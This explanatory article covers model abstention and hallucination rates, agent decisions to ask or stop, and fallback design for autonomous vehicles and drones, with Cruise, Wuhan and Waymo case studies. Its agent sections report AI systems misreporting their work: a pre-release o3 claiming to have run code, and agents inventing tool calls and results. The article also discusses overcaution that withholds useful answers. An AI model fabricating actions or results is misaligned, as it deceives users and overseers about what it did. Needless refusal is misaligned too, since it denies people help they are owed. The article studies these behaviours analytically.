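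Another objection is that benchmarks are not the only cause of guessing. Developers also train models on human ratings, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Even if a company reformed all its benchmarks, these ratings could still train its models to guess.

Penalties for wrong answers also increase the effect of mistakes in the answer key. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test, contain errors. If each error made the official answer wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 94% under ordinary grading but only 74% with a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer. Ravikumar still supports penalties and separate reporting of abstention and calibration, but does not consider benchmark reform enough on its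 own.

The *Nature* paper acknowledges that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, and that its three outcomes (right, wrong and abstained) do not cover hedged answers such as "I would guess". The scheme also gives a useful clarifying question the same score as a bare refusal. It suits factual questions with one right answer much better than questions like those about the dog's dose or the unnamed war.

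The argument's arithmetic is sound, and training with penalties clearly reduces guessing. There is less evidence that new leaderboards would change the models companies release.

### What a 59% hallucination rate means

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, does penalise guessing. Its main score adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining. When it appeared in 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, according to Ravikumar.

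The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate". *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's October post, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These figures do not mean that 59% of Astra's answers were wrong. The rate counts only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and measures how often it guessed on them instead of abstaining:

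hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions)

Two invented models show how misleading the rate can be on its own.

| Out of 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong | 24 | 24 |
| Abstained | 16 | 56 |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 30% |
| Selective risk (errors among answers given) | 29% | 55% |

Model B has half the hallucination rate of model A, but it gives as many wrong answers and far fewer right ones, so its answers are less likely to be correct.

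The gap between 59% and 4% still matters. If two models with these rates each fail to answer 40 questions out of 100 correctly, the first gives about 24 wrong answers and the second gives one or two, and each declines the rest of the 40. Someone looking up a drug dose would usually prefer the second. A buyer also needs to know how many of the declined questions the more cautious model could have answered correctly, which a developer can estimate by making it guess.

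### Agents with missing information or broken tools

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by editing files, searching databases or sending email. If an agent makes a wrong assumption, it can take many more steps based on it before anyone looks, whereas a chatbot's wrong assumption produces a bad paragraph that someone may notice.

In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed details from real bug reports and asked agents to fix the bugs. Some agents could question a simulated user who had the full report, and those that did got useful information and fixed considerably more bugs. But the models were poor at telling complete reports from incomplete ones, so they often didn't ask questions unless specifically told to.

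Robot-planning models have a similar weakness. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether these models would abstain when appropriate, using 6,069 pairs of an image and an instruction. Abstention rates ranged from 9.2% for Qwen 3.5 27B to 39.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model made for robots, abstained on only 16.5%. GPT-5.4 abstained less when it had more time to reason, as s1.1 did on mathematics.

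#### Invented tools and results

Ravikumar describes experiments by Yin and colleagues in which an agent needed a tool but had none, or had only an irrelevant one. Training models to reason made them more likely to invent a tool call, even when the training used only school mathematics and no tools. Instructions in the prompt helped only slightly. Further training reduced the problem but made the models less useful.

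Some models also invent results for tasks they cannot perform. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by the research organisation Transluce in April 2025, reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so. In one case it said it had used a laptop. Developers can reduce this behaviour. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, reports that GPT-5 deceived users much less often than o3 when the browsing tool was broken.

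The software around an agent can record every tool call and insert the results itself, so that the model never writes them. A second program can then compare the agent's report with the record, which makes false claims easier to catch. If the agent reports that all tests passed but the record contains no test run, the software should block the report.

Tools need to report failure clearly too. Suppose an agent checks a prescription against a database of drug interactions, and the database times out. If the tool returns an empty list, the agent will probably write "no interactions found", which is a silent failure caused by the tool. The tool should return an error that software can't confuse with an empty result, and the agent should write "interactions not checked".

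A failed action is harder to handle than a failed search, because it may have partly worked. If a payment tool stops responding, the payment may or may not have gone through, and an agent that retries may pay twice. The agent should first check the account's recent transactions, and stop if it can't find out whether the payment went through.

### When an agent should ask, proceed or stop

Chow's rule applies to questions too. If the agent's preferred reading of a request is right with probability *p*, a question costs the user *a* minutes and a wrong reading takes *E* minutes to put right, the agent should ask when

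(1 − *p*) × *E* > *a*

For example, suppose a user tells an agent to "clear out the old reports", and the agent is 80% sure this means everything from before 2024. Asking the user would take 3 minutes. If the agent moves the files to an archive folder, a mistake would take 5 minutes to reverse, so the expected loss is 1 minute and the agent should go ahead and tell the user what it did. If it deletes the files permanently, it might take 300 minutes to reconstruct them after a mistake, so the expected loss is 60 minutes and the agent should ask first.

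Often the best solution is to make *E* smaller. An agent can work on a copy of the code, save an email as a draft or put items in a shopping basket without paying. It can then do most of the job and ask one question before the step it can't undo. This is especially useful when the user is asleep or in a meeting, because a question at the start would hold up the whole job.

An agent should ask a clarifying question only if the answer could change what it does. It should also look for the answer first, since a user who has already stated a deadline in an attached document will be annoyed to be asked about it. If several questions remain, sending them together interrupts the user only once.

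An agent should stop when the next step is irreversible, the uncertainty is serious and nobody is available to resolve it. It should also stop if continuing would require access the user has not granted, however confident it is about the user's wishes. *Knowing When to Quit* cites experiments by Bonagiri and colleagues in which telling tool-using agents to quit when uncertain made them substantially safer and barely less helpful.

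#### The cost of too much caution

A similar rule for chatbots might have greater drawbacks. When Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer "I don't know" to wrong answers, one method cut its accuracy on the answerable questions in one dataset to 69.6%, compared with at least 87% for the other methods. They also warn that a medical system might withhold life-saving information that it has.

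An agent can also ask too many questions. If it asks 12 questions that each take 3 minutes to answer, the user spends 36 minutes, which may be longer than the task would have taken without the agent. Users who get too many questions are also likely to start approving everything without reading it, so asking the one important question no longer prevents harm.

Developers can find an agent's unnecessary questions by recording what it would have assumed and comparing that with the user's reply. Suppose users confirm the assumption in 49 cases out of 50, and asking takes 3 minutes. If a mistake wastes 20 minutes, asking prevents an average loss of only 0.4 minutes, so the agent should state its assumption instead of asking. If a mistake wastes 300 minutes, asking prevents an average loss of 6 minutes, so the agent should keep asking.

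## Choosing what the system does when it cannot continue normally

An agent that stops halfway through sorting files usually does no harm, because the files stay where they are until somebody replies. A car or an aircraft is still moving when it detects a problem, so its designers have to choose in advance what it will do when it cannot continue normally. The choice of this fallback depends mostly on what harm an immediate stop would cause.

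Stopping the X-ray system does little harm, because the films go back to the radiologists as they did before the system was introduced. This is a fail-safe design, in which a failure leads to a state with acceptably low risk. It is safe only because there are still enough radiologists to read the films. If the hospital had cut its night staff because of the software, the same shutdown would leave urgent films unread until morning.

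An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its flight controls have to be fail-operational, meaning they keep performing their essential function after a failure. Manufacturers achieve this with spare computers, sensors and power supplies, and with reduced-function designs, which drop some functions to keep the most important ones. In Airbus airliners with electronic flight controls, the computers normally prevent the pilots from stalling the aircraft. After certain failures, the computers switch to simpler control rules that still let the pilots control the aircraft but remove some of this protection.

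A car on an elevated road is harder to classify. Suppose that a car stopped in the middle lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit by another vehicle each minute, and that help takes 20 minutes to arrive. Stopping there carries a total risk of about 2%. If only the front camera has failed, the car might be able to drive slowly to the shoulder using radar and side cameras at a 0.5% risk, so it should drive to the shoulder. If the side cameras have failed too, the risk of driving on might be 5%, so the car should stop where it is. On a quiet street at 20 mph, it could stop at once in either case.

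### The parts of a fallback

A fallback starts with a trigger, a measurable event that ends normal operation. The cars in the Waymo flooding recall could detect potentially impassable water, but on faster roads detecting it did not reliably make them stop. Hodge and colleagues' plan for deploying a system includes the response to each alert, from the immediate action to the steps that correct the cause.

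The designers then work out how much time the system has. The invented car from earlier needs 76 metres to stop from 65 mph on a dry road. If its front camera fails when the last good image showed 120 metres of clear road, the car can travel another 44 metres before it has to brake. At 29 metres per second, it has 1.5 seconds to detect the failure and choose what to do. A fallback that begins by asking a remote operator would be too slow unless the car braked while it waited.

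Within that time the car chooses from a sequence of ever simpler behaviours, each of which needs fewer working parts than the one before.

| Behaviour | What must still work | End state |
|---|---|---|
| Drive at 40 mph to the next exit | Radar, all side cameras, map, steering, brakes | Parked off the main road |
| Move to the shoulder | Radar, camera on that side, map, steering, brakes | Stopped on the shoulder |
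| Slow down in lane | Map, steering, brakes | Stopped in lane with hazard lights on |
| Brake hard | Brakes | Stopped wherever it is |

The car uses the first behaviour in the table whose requirements it can confirm. If another part fails on the way to the shoulder, the car switches to the next behaviour whose requirements it can still confirm.

The end state should remain safe without further action by the system. A stopped car needs a parking brake that holds, hazard lights that last until help arrives and doors that open from inside. Someone also has to know where it is. A drone hovering while it waits for instructions has not reached a safe end state, because its battery is running down.

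#### Resuming normal operation

Suppose the car leaves normal operation when visibility falls below 100 metres and resumes when it rises above 100. In patchy fog, successive readings of 104, 97, 103, 96, 105 and 98 metres would make the car switch five times. Each switch changes its speed, which confuses the drivers behind.

Engineers prevent this by using two thresholds, a technique called hysteresis. The car might leave normal operation below 100 metres but resume only after visibility has stayed above 150 metres for five minutes. The same six readings then cause only one switch, but the car sometimes drives slowly for several minutes after the fog has cleared.

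For some faults, waiting is not a reliable way to tell whether the problem is fixed. A camera that froze once and then recovered may freeze again, so the car should continue with reduced function until a technician has inspected it.

#### Not relying on the part that failed

A plan to pull over won't work if it depends on the camera whose failure triggered it. The main computer can't be relied on to report its own failure either, because a crashed computer sends nothing. Engineers often have the main computer send a short signal, called a heartbeat, perhaps ten times a second. If three signals in a row fail to arrive, a separate computer takes control.

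Backup components help less when the same cause can disable them all. Suppose each of three flight computers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures were independent, the chance of losing all three in the same hour would be (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹². If 1% of a computer's failures have a cause that disables all three, such as a shared software bug, the chance is about 10⁻⁶, a million times higher. A second neural network trained on the same images as the first is similarly a weak backup because it will probably misread many of the same scenes.

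### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex architecture, a way to use capable software that is too complex to verify fully. It has a capable but unproven controller, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches control between them.

Everything depends on the recovery region *R*, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. Engineers calculate it in advance. For systems that a linear model describes well, they can use an ellipsoid:

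*R* = {*x* : *x*ᵀ*Px* ≤ 1}

Here *x* lists how far quantities such as tilt and speed are from their desired values, and the matrix *P* sets how much each deviation matters. While the system runs, the same steps repeat many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would produce by the next step.
3. If that state is inside *R*, the monitor lets the command through.
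4. If it is outside *R*, the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.
5. The complex controller gets control back only when the system is well inside *R*, for the same reason that the car in fog needs two thresholds.

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 31 metres from a stopped lorry. Its simple controller only brakes, at 7 metres per second squared, so the car can recover as long as the gap is at least *v*²/(2 × 7), which is 28.6 metres at its current speed. The complex controller has the lorry's speed wrong and commands the car to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for the next tenth of a second. The gap would then be 28.99 metres, but the car would need 29.15 metres to stop. The monitor therefore rejects the command and the car brakes, stopping 2.4 metres from the lorry. If the monitor had waited until the car left the recovery region, the simple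 controller could no longer have prevented a collision.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example of the two-controller idea. The plane's normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller used control laws from the older 747.

Simplex protects against bad commands but not against bad measurements. If a camera misses the lorry, the monitor calculates an infinite gap and approves the acceleration. The monitor therefore needs its own data about the road, preferably from a different kind of sensor. Simplex also needs a simple controller that works. Braking can fill that role for avoiding a collision, but no simple, verified program can read a chest X-ray, so the hospital's fallback has to be a person.

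### Fallbacks that use language models

A delivery drone with a blocked landing pad might need to hover, land in a field or use a rooftop, depending on why the pad is blocked. Language models can reason about unusual situations like this, but they may take longer to answer than the drone can wait.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that combines a fast model with a slow one. The fast model turns a description of what the camera shows into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with descriptions from normal flights. If the scene is too different, the system raises an alarm, and the slower large language model decides whether the unusual thing is dangerous and, if so, which of several prepared recovery sites to use.

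The drone also has to avoid flying past the point where it can still reach those sites. AESOP plans a path to each site and requires all the paths to begin with the same commands:

*u*ᵢ(*t*) = *u*ⱼ(*t*) for all sites *i* and *j*, until time *K*

where *u* is the command to the motors and *K* is the longest the language model should take. The drone can therefore start on the shared part of the paths before it knows which site it will use. In practice it usually slows down, which keeps more sites within reach.

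The drone reached the site chosen by the language model in 100% of 500 simulated scenarios. An earlier method that ignored the model's delay did so in 23%, and one that planned a recovery only after detecting danger did so in 15%. These figures don't measure whether the model chose the right site. In a separate test on written descriptions of unusual scenes for an air taxi, the best model, GPT-4, called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous scenes and 10% of the harmless ones.

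The mathematical guarantee also fails if the answer arrives after time *K*. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds, but when the researchers queried GPT-4 over the internet from the drone's onboard computer and had it reason step by step, it took 18.9 seconds on average. Today's models may be faster, but any drone that relies on a remote model can lose its connection, so it needs a default site in case no answer arrives by the deadline.

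#### Preparing the fallback in advance

AESOP's engineers had to define the recovery sites by hand. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor called FORTRESS that finds these sites during normal flight. A person writes a general strategy, such as landing on an empty flat roof. A vision-language model then marks suitable places in the camera image, and the software stores their coordinates.

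Another model lists ways things could go wrong in the area, such as "near human" or "high temperature". For each danger, the software measures how similar in meaning it is to descriptions of scenes known to be safe. If the description of a new place is closer to the danger than nearly all the safe descriptions are, the software treats that place as dangerous. It can flag a person on a ladder even if the safe examples include people and ladders separately.

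Preparing in advance lets a system respond faster to an alarm. On the drone, finding landing sites took 5.8 seconds on average, listing dangers took at least 3.7 seconds, and setting the thresholds took at least 3.9 seconds. With this work already done, the drone needed only 0.01 seconds to evaluate a place and 1.3 seconds to plan a path after an alarm. Starting everything at the alarm would have taken about 15 seconds.

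FORTRESS was about as accurate as slower models in a test with data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction. Its best version recognised 82% of dangerous scenes and 98% of safe ones. The reasoning model o4-mini, which judged each scene directly, recognised all the dangerous scenes but only 70% of the safe ones. But FORTRESS's accuracy depended heavily on which model it used to represent meaning. With the model that did best on descriptions of boat scenes, it recognised only 59% of the robot's dangerous scenes, so a developer would have to test several models on the robot's own surroundings.

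In simulation, FORTRESS also planned safe landings more often than AESOP and another earlier method. But it can only head for fixed places, and it surrounds each danger with a zone of fixed size. Ganai and colleagues leave merging into a moving lane of traffic for future work, which a car would often have to do to leave an elevated road.

### Moving a prediction towards a default

Many models produce predictions instead of movements, and these need fallbacks too. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, describe a method that gradually replaces a model's prediction with a chosen default as the input becomes less familiar:

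*p*(*y* | *x*) = *T*(*x*) × *p*_model(*y* | *x*) + [1 − *T*(*x*)] × *p*_default(*y* | *x*)

*T*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*g*(*D*(*x*))))

*D*(*x*) measures how unusual the input *x* is, usually with the Mahalanobis distance described earlier. The function *g* is a small neural network with only positive weights, so its output never falls as *D* rises. The trust *T* therefore never rises as inputs become more unusual, and approaches 0 for extreme ones. For models that predict a number, the standard default is a bell curve with the mean and spread of the model's predictions on its training data.

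Developers fit *g* on labelled examples that the model has not seen, without changing the model. These examples can come from the same source as the training data, because some of them will be more unusual than others. When Ziomek and colleagues removed the most unusual examples, performance on shifted data typically fell much more than when they removed the same number at random. Cleaning the validation data by deleting odd cases could therefore weaken the method.

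Suppose a model predicts that a patient will stay in hospital for 30 days, with a standard deviation of 2, while the default is 5 days with a standard deviation of 4. The combined prediction has

mean = *T* × 30 + (1 − *T*) × 5

variance = *T* × 2² + (1 − *T*) × 4² + *T*(1 − *T*) × (30 − 5)²

With *T* = 0.9, the prediction is 27.5 days with a standard deviation of 7.8. With *T* = 0.5, it is 17.5 days with a standard deviation of 12.9. The standard deviation grows because the last term reflects the disagreement between the model and the default. But when *T* reaches 0, it falls to 4, so the system appears more certain about a very strange patient than about a slightly strange one. This makes sense only if very strange patients stay about as long as average ones. A hospital that doubts this should choose a much wider default.

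The table shows results on shifted data. Log loss is the negative log of the probability density the method assigned to the true value. Lower is better for both measures. The "best alternative" is whichever other correction method did best in each test.

| Shifted data | Measure | Original model | Best alternative | TrustMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged photographs of faces | Log loss | 8.36 | 2.12 | 1.57 |
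| Weather at new places and times | Log loss | 1.64 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Yelp reviews, after training on Amazon reviews | Log loss | 1.72 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| Damaged photographs, 100 categories | ECE | 0.288 | 0.225 | 0.192 |
| Damaged ImageNet photographs | ECE | 0.028 | 0.039 | 0.021 |

The gain was large for faces, but in most other tests the differences from the best alternative were small or within chance. In the ImageNet test, the original model was already well calibrated on the damaged images, and temperature scaling raised its ECE to 0.101. TrustMix avoided that harm and also improved calibration on undamaged images, from 0.058 to 0.018, but it did not improve log loss on the damaged ones.

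The method also depends on the model doing worse on unusual inputs. In every task, loss tended to be higher on inputs with a higher *D*, but the rank correlations were only 0.08 to 0.49. Ziomek and colleagues consider the choice of default the main limitation, since moving predictions towards a bad default makes them worse.

A default can also hide a problem, just as filled-in values do. A doctor who sees "5 days" can't tell whether this is the model's prediction for the patient or just the average, so the system should display a flag when *T* is low. Mixing also doesn't suit every kind of output. For example, if a vehicle can steer left or right around an obstacle, averaging the two would send it straight into the obstacle.

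### Cruise: moving when the car should have stayed still

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi braked but ran her over, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

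The car pulled over because its fallback after a collision was supposed to bring it to a minimal risk condition, and the side of the road is usually safer than a traffic lane. In a report that Cruise published in January 2024, the engineering firm Exponent found that the car had lost track of the woman and wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it followed a procedure designed for a different accident.

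In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. Cruise said in its recall report that after some collisions the cars could attempt to pull out of traffic when they should have stayed still. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The new software kept the car stationary after more kinds of collision.

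The fallback relied on the same perception system that had just failed to interpret the accident correctly. A safer rule would require positive evidence that moving is safe before the car moves again. If the car was tracking a pedestrian before the impact and can't locate that person afterwards, it should stay still until someone has checked. Some cars will then block a lane after a minor bump, but that delay is much less harmful than dragging a person.

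### Wuhan: stopping where the cars should have kept moving

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped across Wuhan. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that some passengers were afraid to get out because their cars were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police said nobody was hurt. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars from behind.

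HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* reports that one passenger spent nearly two hours in a car stopped on an elevated road between fast-moving lorries, and that the emergency button did not connect. The car then drove itself to the shoulder. If this account is right, the car could still drive by then and had a safer place to go, but the account does not show whether it could have reached the shoulder at the start.

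#### Competing explanations

The police gave "system failure" as a preliminary finding and said they were still investigating. Published accounts of the cause conflict. According to a July column, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. Customer service had also told passengers there was a network problem.

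NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, gives a very different account. It reports a preliminary finding that Baidu engineers had ordered the moving cars to stop so they could collect data, and says investigators expected to finish their report by the end of May.

City officials promised in April to publish their conclusions. By 5 September Baidu had not disclosed the cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), and no final official finding appears to be public. The lost connection is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

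The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If the connection failed, the cars needed a fallback that could find a safe stopping place without the cloud. If engineers sent a stop command, each car should have checked its location and delayed the stop until it was off the elevated road. Baidu should also have tested such a command on one parked car before sending it to a whole fleet. Neither a lost connection nor a routine command should by itself have stopped a working car in a fast lane.

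#### One fallback across a whole fleet

A fallback that is acceptable for one car can be dangerous when 100 cars use it at once. Suppose ten recovery crews each take 15 minutes to reach and move a car. A single stopped car waits 15 minutes, but when 100 stop together, the last ten wait 150 minutes. If every car stops in a fast lane and faces the earlier risk of 1 in 1,000 per minute, a single car has about a 1.5% chance of being hit, while 100 cars stopped together would have about eight collisions on average.

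Designers therefore have to look for triggers that many cars share, such as a cloud outage, a software update or a power cut like the one that stopped Waymo's cars in San Francisco in December 2025. A car that loses its connection can finish its trip, or drive to the nearest safe stopping place if it can't finish. Cars that use their own sensors to choose where to stop are less likely to block the same road together.

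China stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars after the Wuhan incident, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*, reported in July that permits were available again. Baidu's service returned to parts of Wuhan in August, though FintecDaily describes it as limited to outlying areas with simpler roads, away from the busy centre. Restricting the service to these areas lowers the risk from a stopped car, whether or not Baidu has changed the fallback.

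### What the driving rules require

China's draft mandatory safety standard for automated driving covers lost connections. The version submitted for approval, completed on 16 June 2026, requires the onboard system to respond reasonably by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to the July column. Manufacturers could still use remote staff but could not rely on them to handle these failures. If a lost connection caused the Wuhan stoppage, the main question under this rule would be whether stopping in a fast lane was a reasonable response.

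UN Regulation No. 157 is more detailed but covers only cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane while a person remains available to take over. When the system reaches its limits, it must ask the driver to take control. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. If there is a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

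During the manoeuvre the car switches on its hazard lights and normally decelerates at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Stopping from 65 mph would therefore take at least 7 seconds and 105 metres. The driver then has to restart the vehicle before the system will engage again, a stricter condition for resuming than a second threshold.

The regulation originally had the car stop in its lane. Later amendments let suitably equipped cars change lanes to reach a safer place, but stopping in the lane can still comply. The regulation did not apply to the cars in San Francisco or Wuhan, because they had no driver and neither the United States nor China belongs to the agreement behind it. The UN forum that writes vehicle rules scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation that would also cover driverless cars.

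## Handing flagged cases to people

A hospital can send a doubtful X-ray to a radiologist, and a robotaxi can stop and contact a remote adviser. The handover works only if somebody is free, has enough time, can see the system's input and knows why the case was flagged.

Handoffs differ most in how much time the person has. When a car's automation reaches its limits, the driver has seconds to act and may have been reading email. A remote adviser may have a minute while the car waits, but other cars may be waiting too. A radiologist can often leave a flagged film for an hour and look up the patient's old scans, as long as the urgent films are at the top of the queue.

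### How quickly drivers take over

Takeover time usually means the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. In one large collection of results, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 65 mph, a car travels 79 metres in 2.72 seconds.

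Averages hide the slow drivers, who matter most for safety. In *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, drivers took 3.98 seconds on average to respond, but the slowest took 16.30 seconds, enough time to travel about 470 metres at 65 mph. Under the 10-second minimum in UN Regulation No. 157, that driver could have responded too late.

Drivers take longer to take back control from an automated car if they are holding a phone or looking away from the road. According to *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, they respond faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual alert alone, and faster if they have already practised a takeover. It found no consistent effect of age. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) notes that some studies also found slower takeovers in heavy traffic.

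A driver who responds promptly after being woken isn't necessarily fit to drive. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator study in which 24 people napped before the car woke them to drive. Takeover times rose most after light sleep, but drivers made more errors after waking from deeper sleep.

Giving drivers more warning generally helps, although with each extra second they hurry less and take 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer to take over. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites studies in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds of warning, reacted most safely with 7, and understood the situation best with 16 to 30. But Liang and colleagues warn that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. They propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer.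 In the studies they compared, the recommended warning times left an average of 6 seconds after the driver took over.

Some cars give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars in situations that their lane-keeping systems could not handle. The cars asked the driver to take over only about half a second before they left the lane. Such a request is correct but, like Tesla's late camera alerts, comes too late to be much use.

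### Remote advisers

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's remote advisers answer specific questions from a car but do not steer it, and the car can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 advisers were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The typical one-way delay on the connection was 150 milliseconds for advisers in the United States and 250 for those abroad.

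Nobody outside the companies can tell whether 70 is enough. Seven companies answered questions about their remote staff for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, but all refused to disclose how often their cars request help. They also said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the report cites a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote adviser. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety and professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that the safety of the car and its remote assistant must be judged together.

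### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that about 130,000 customers lost power at the peak, around 3 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote adviser to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual volume, and replies slowed. Some cars waited at junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the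 next day.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how the delays affected emergency crews. At 5:14 p.m. a dispatcher sent out an ambulance, which came across a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

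The backlog does not explain everything, since firefighters found a Waymo car in their way at the substation at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge that Waymo describes. Reports to the city were most frequent between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, probably in part because cars still had to cross dark junctions to reach their depots.

Waymo initially treated the number of stops as confidential, then published it on 30 January. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that Waymo counted as needing outside help. Many cars stopped more than once, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes the stops as more than 1,500 robotaxis. Some of the stops were due to ordinary congestion. More than 96% of all the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and Waymo told KQED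 that its own crews or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city recorded at least four such incidents.

#### How a queue gets out of control

An invented example shows how quickly a backlog like this can grow. Suppose 800 cars each meet a dark signal every four minutes, which makes 200 encounters a minute. If 5% of those lead to a request for help, 10 requests arrive a minute. At 30 seconds per answer, that keeps five people busy, so a team of ten seems generous. If the requests were independent, more than the 20 that team can answer in a minute would arrive only about once in ten hours.

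Now suppose the streets become more confusing and the cars ask at 30% of signals. Requests rise to 60 a minute, but ten people can answer only 20, so the backlog initially grows by 40 a minute. It slows down only because waiting cars don't reach any more signals. With *W* cars waiting, the backlog stops growing when

0.3 × (800 − *W*)/4 = 20

which gives *W* ≈ 533. After ten minutes about 280 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 14 minutes. Eventually two thirds of the fleet is stationary, with waits of about 27 minutes.

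The team could have handled any share up to 10%. It was sized for requests that arrive separately, but a blackout makes hundreds of cars request help at once. A faulty update to a hospital's X-ray machine can cause a similar surge. Software should group flags that share a cause so that one person can answer them together. It should also track how fast the queue is growing, because by the time waits are long, hundreds of cars may already be blocking the streets.

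So many roads were blocked that people calling the hotline to report them also had to wait.

#### What Waymo changed

Waymo said it set up the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was small, and was now adapting them to its current size. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, and cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights, a Waymo director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). A sudden rise in requests about them also triggers an internal alert. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, adds that Waymo has created a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

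The regional setting is probably the most useful change, because it reduces the number of requests instead of answering them faster. In the invented example, returning from 30% to 5% has the same effect as adding 25 advisers. But some requests may have been worth making. Police were directing traffic at some junctions during the blackout, and a car that applies the four-way-stop rule there can disobey an officer. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its software in November 2026 over problems that included manually controlled junctions. Cars in a blackout should therefore still ask when they detect a person directing traffic.

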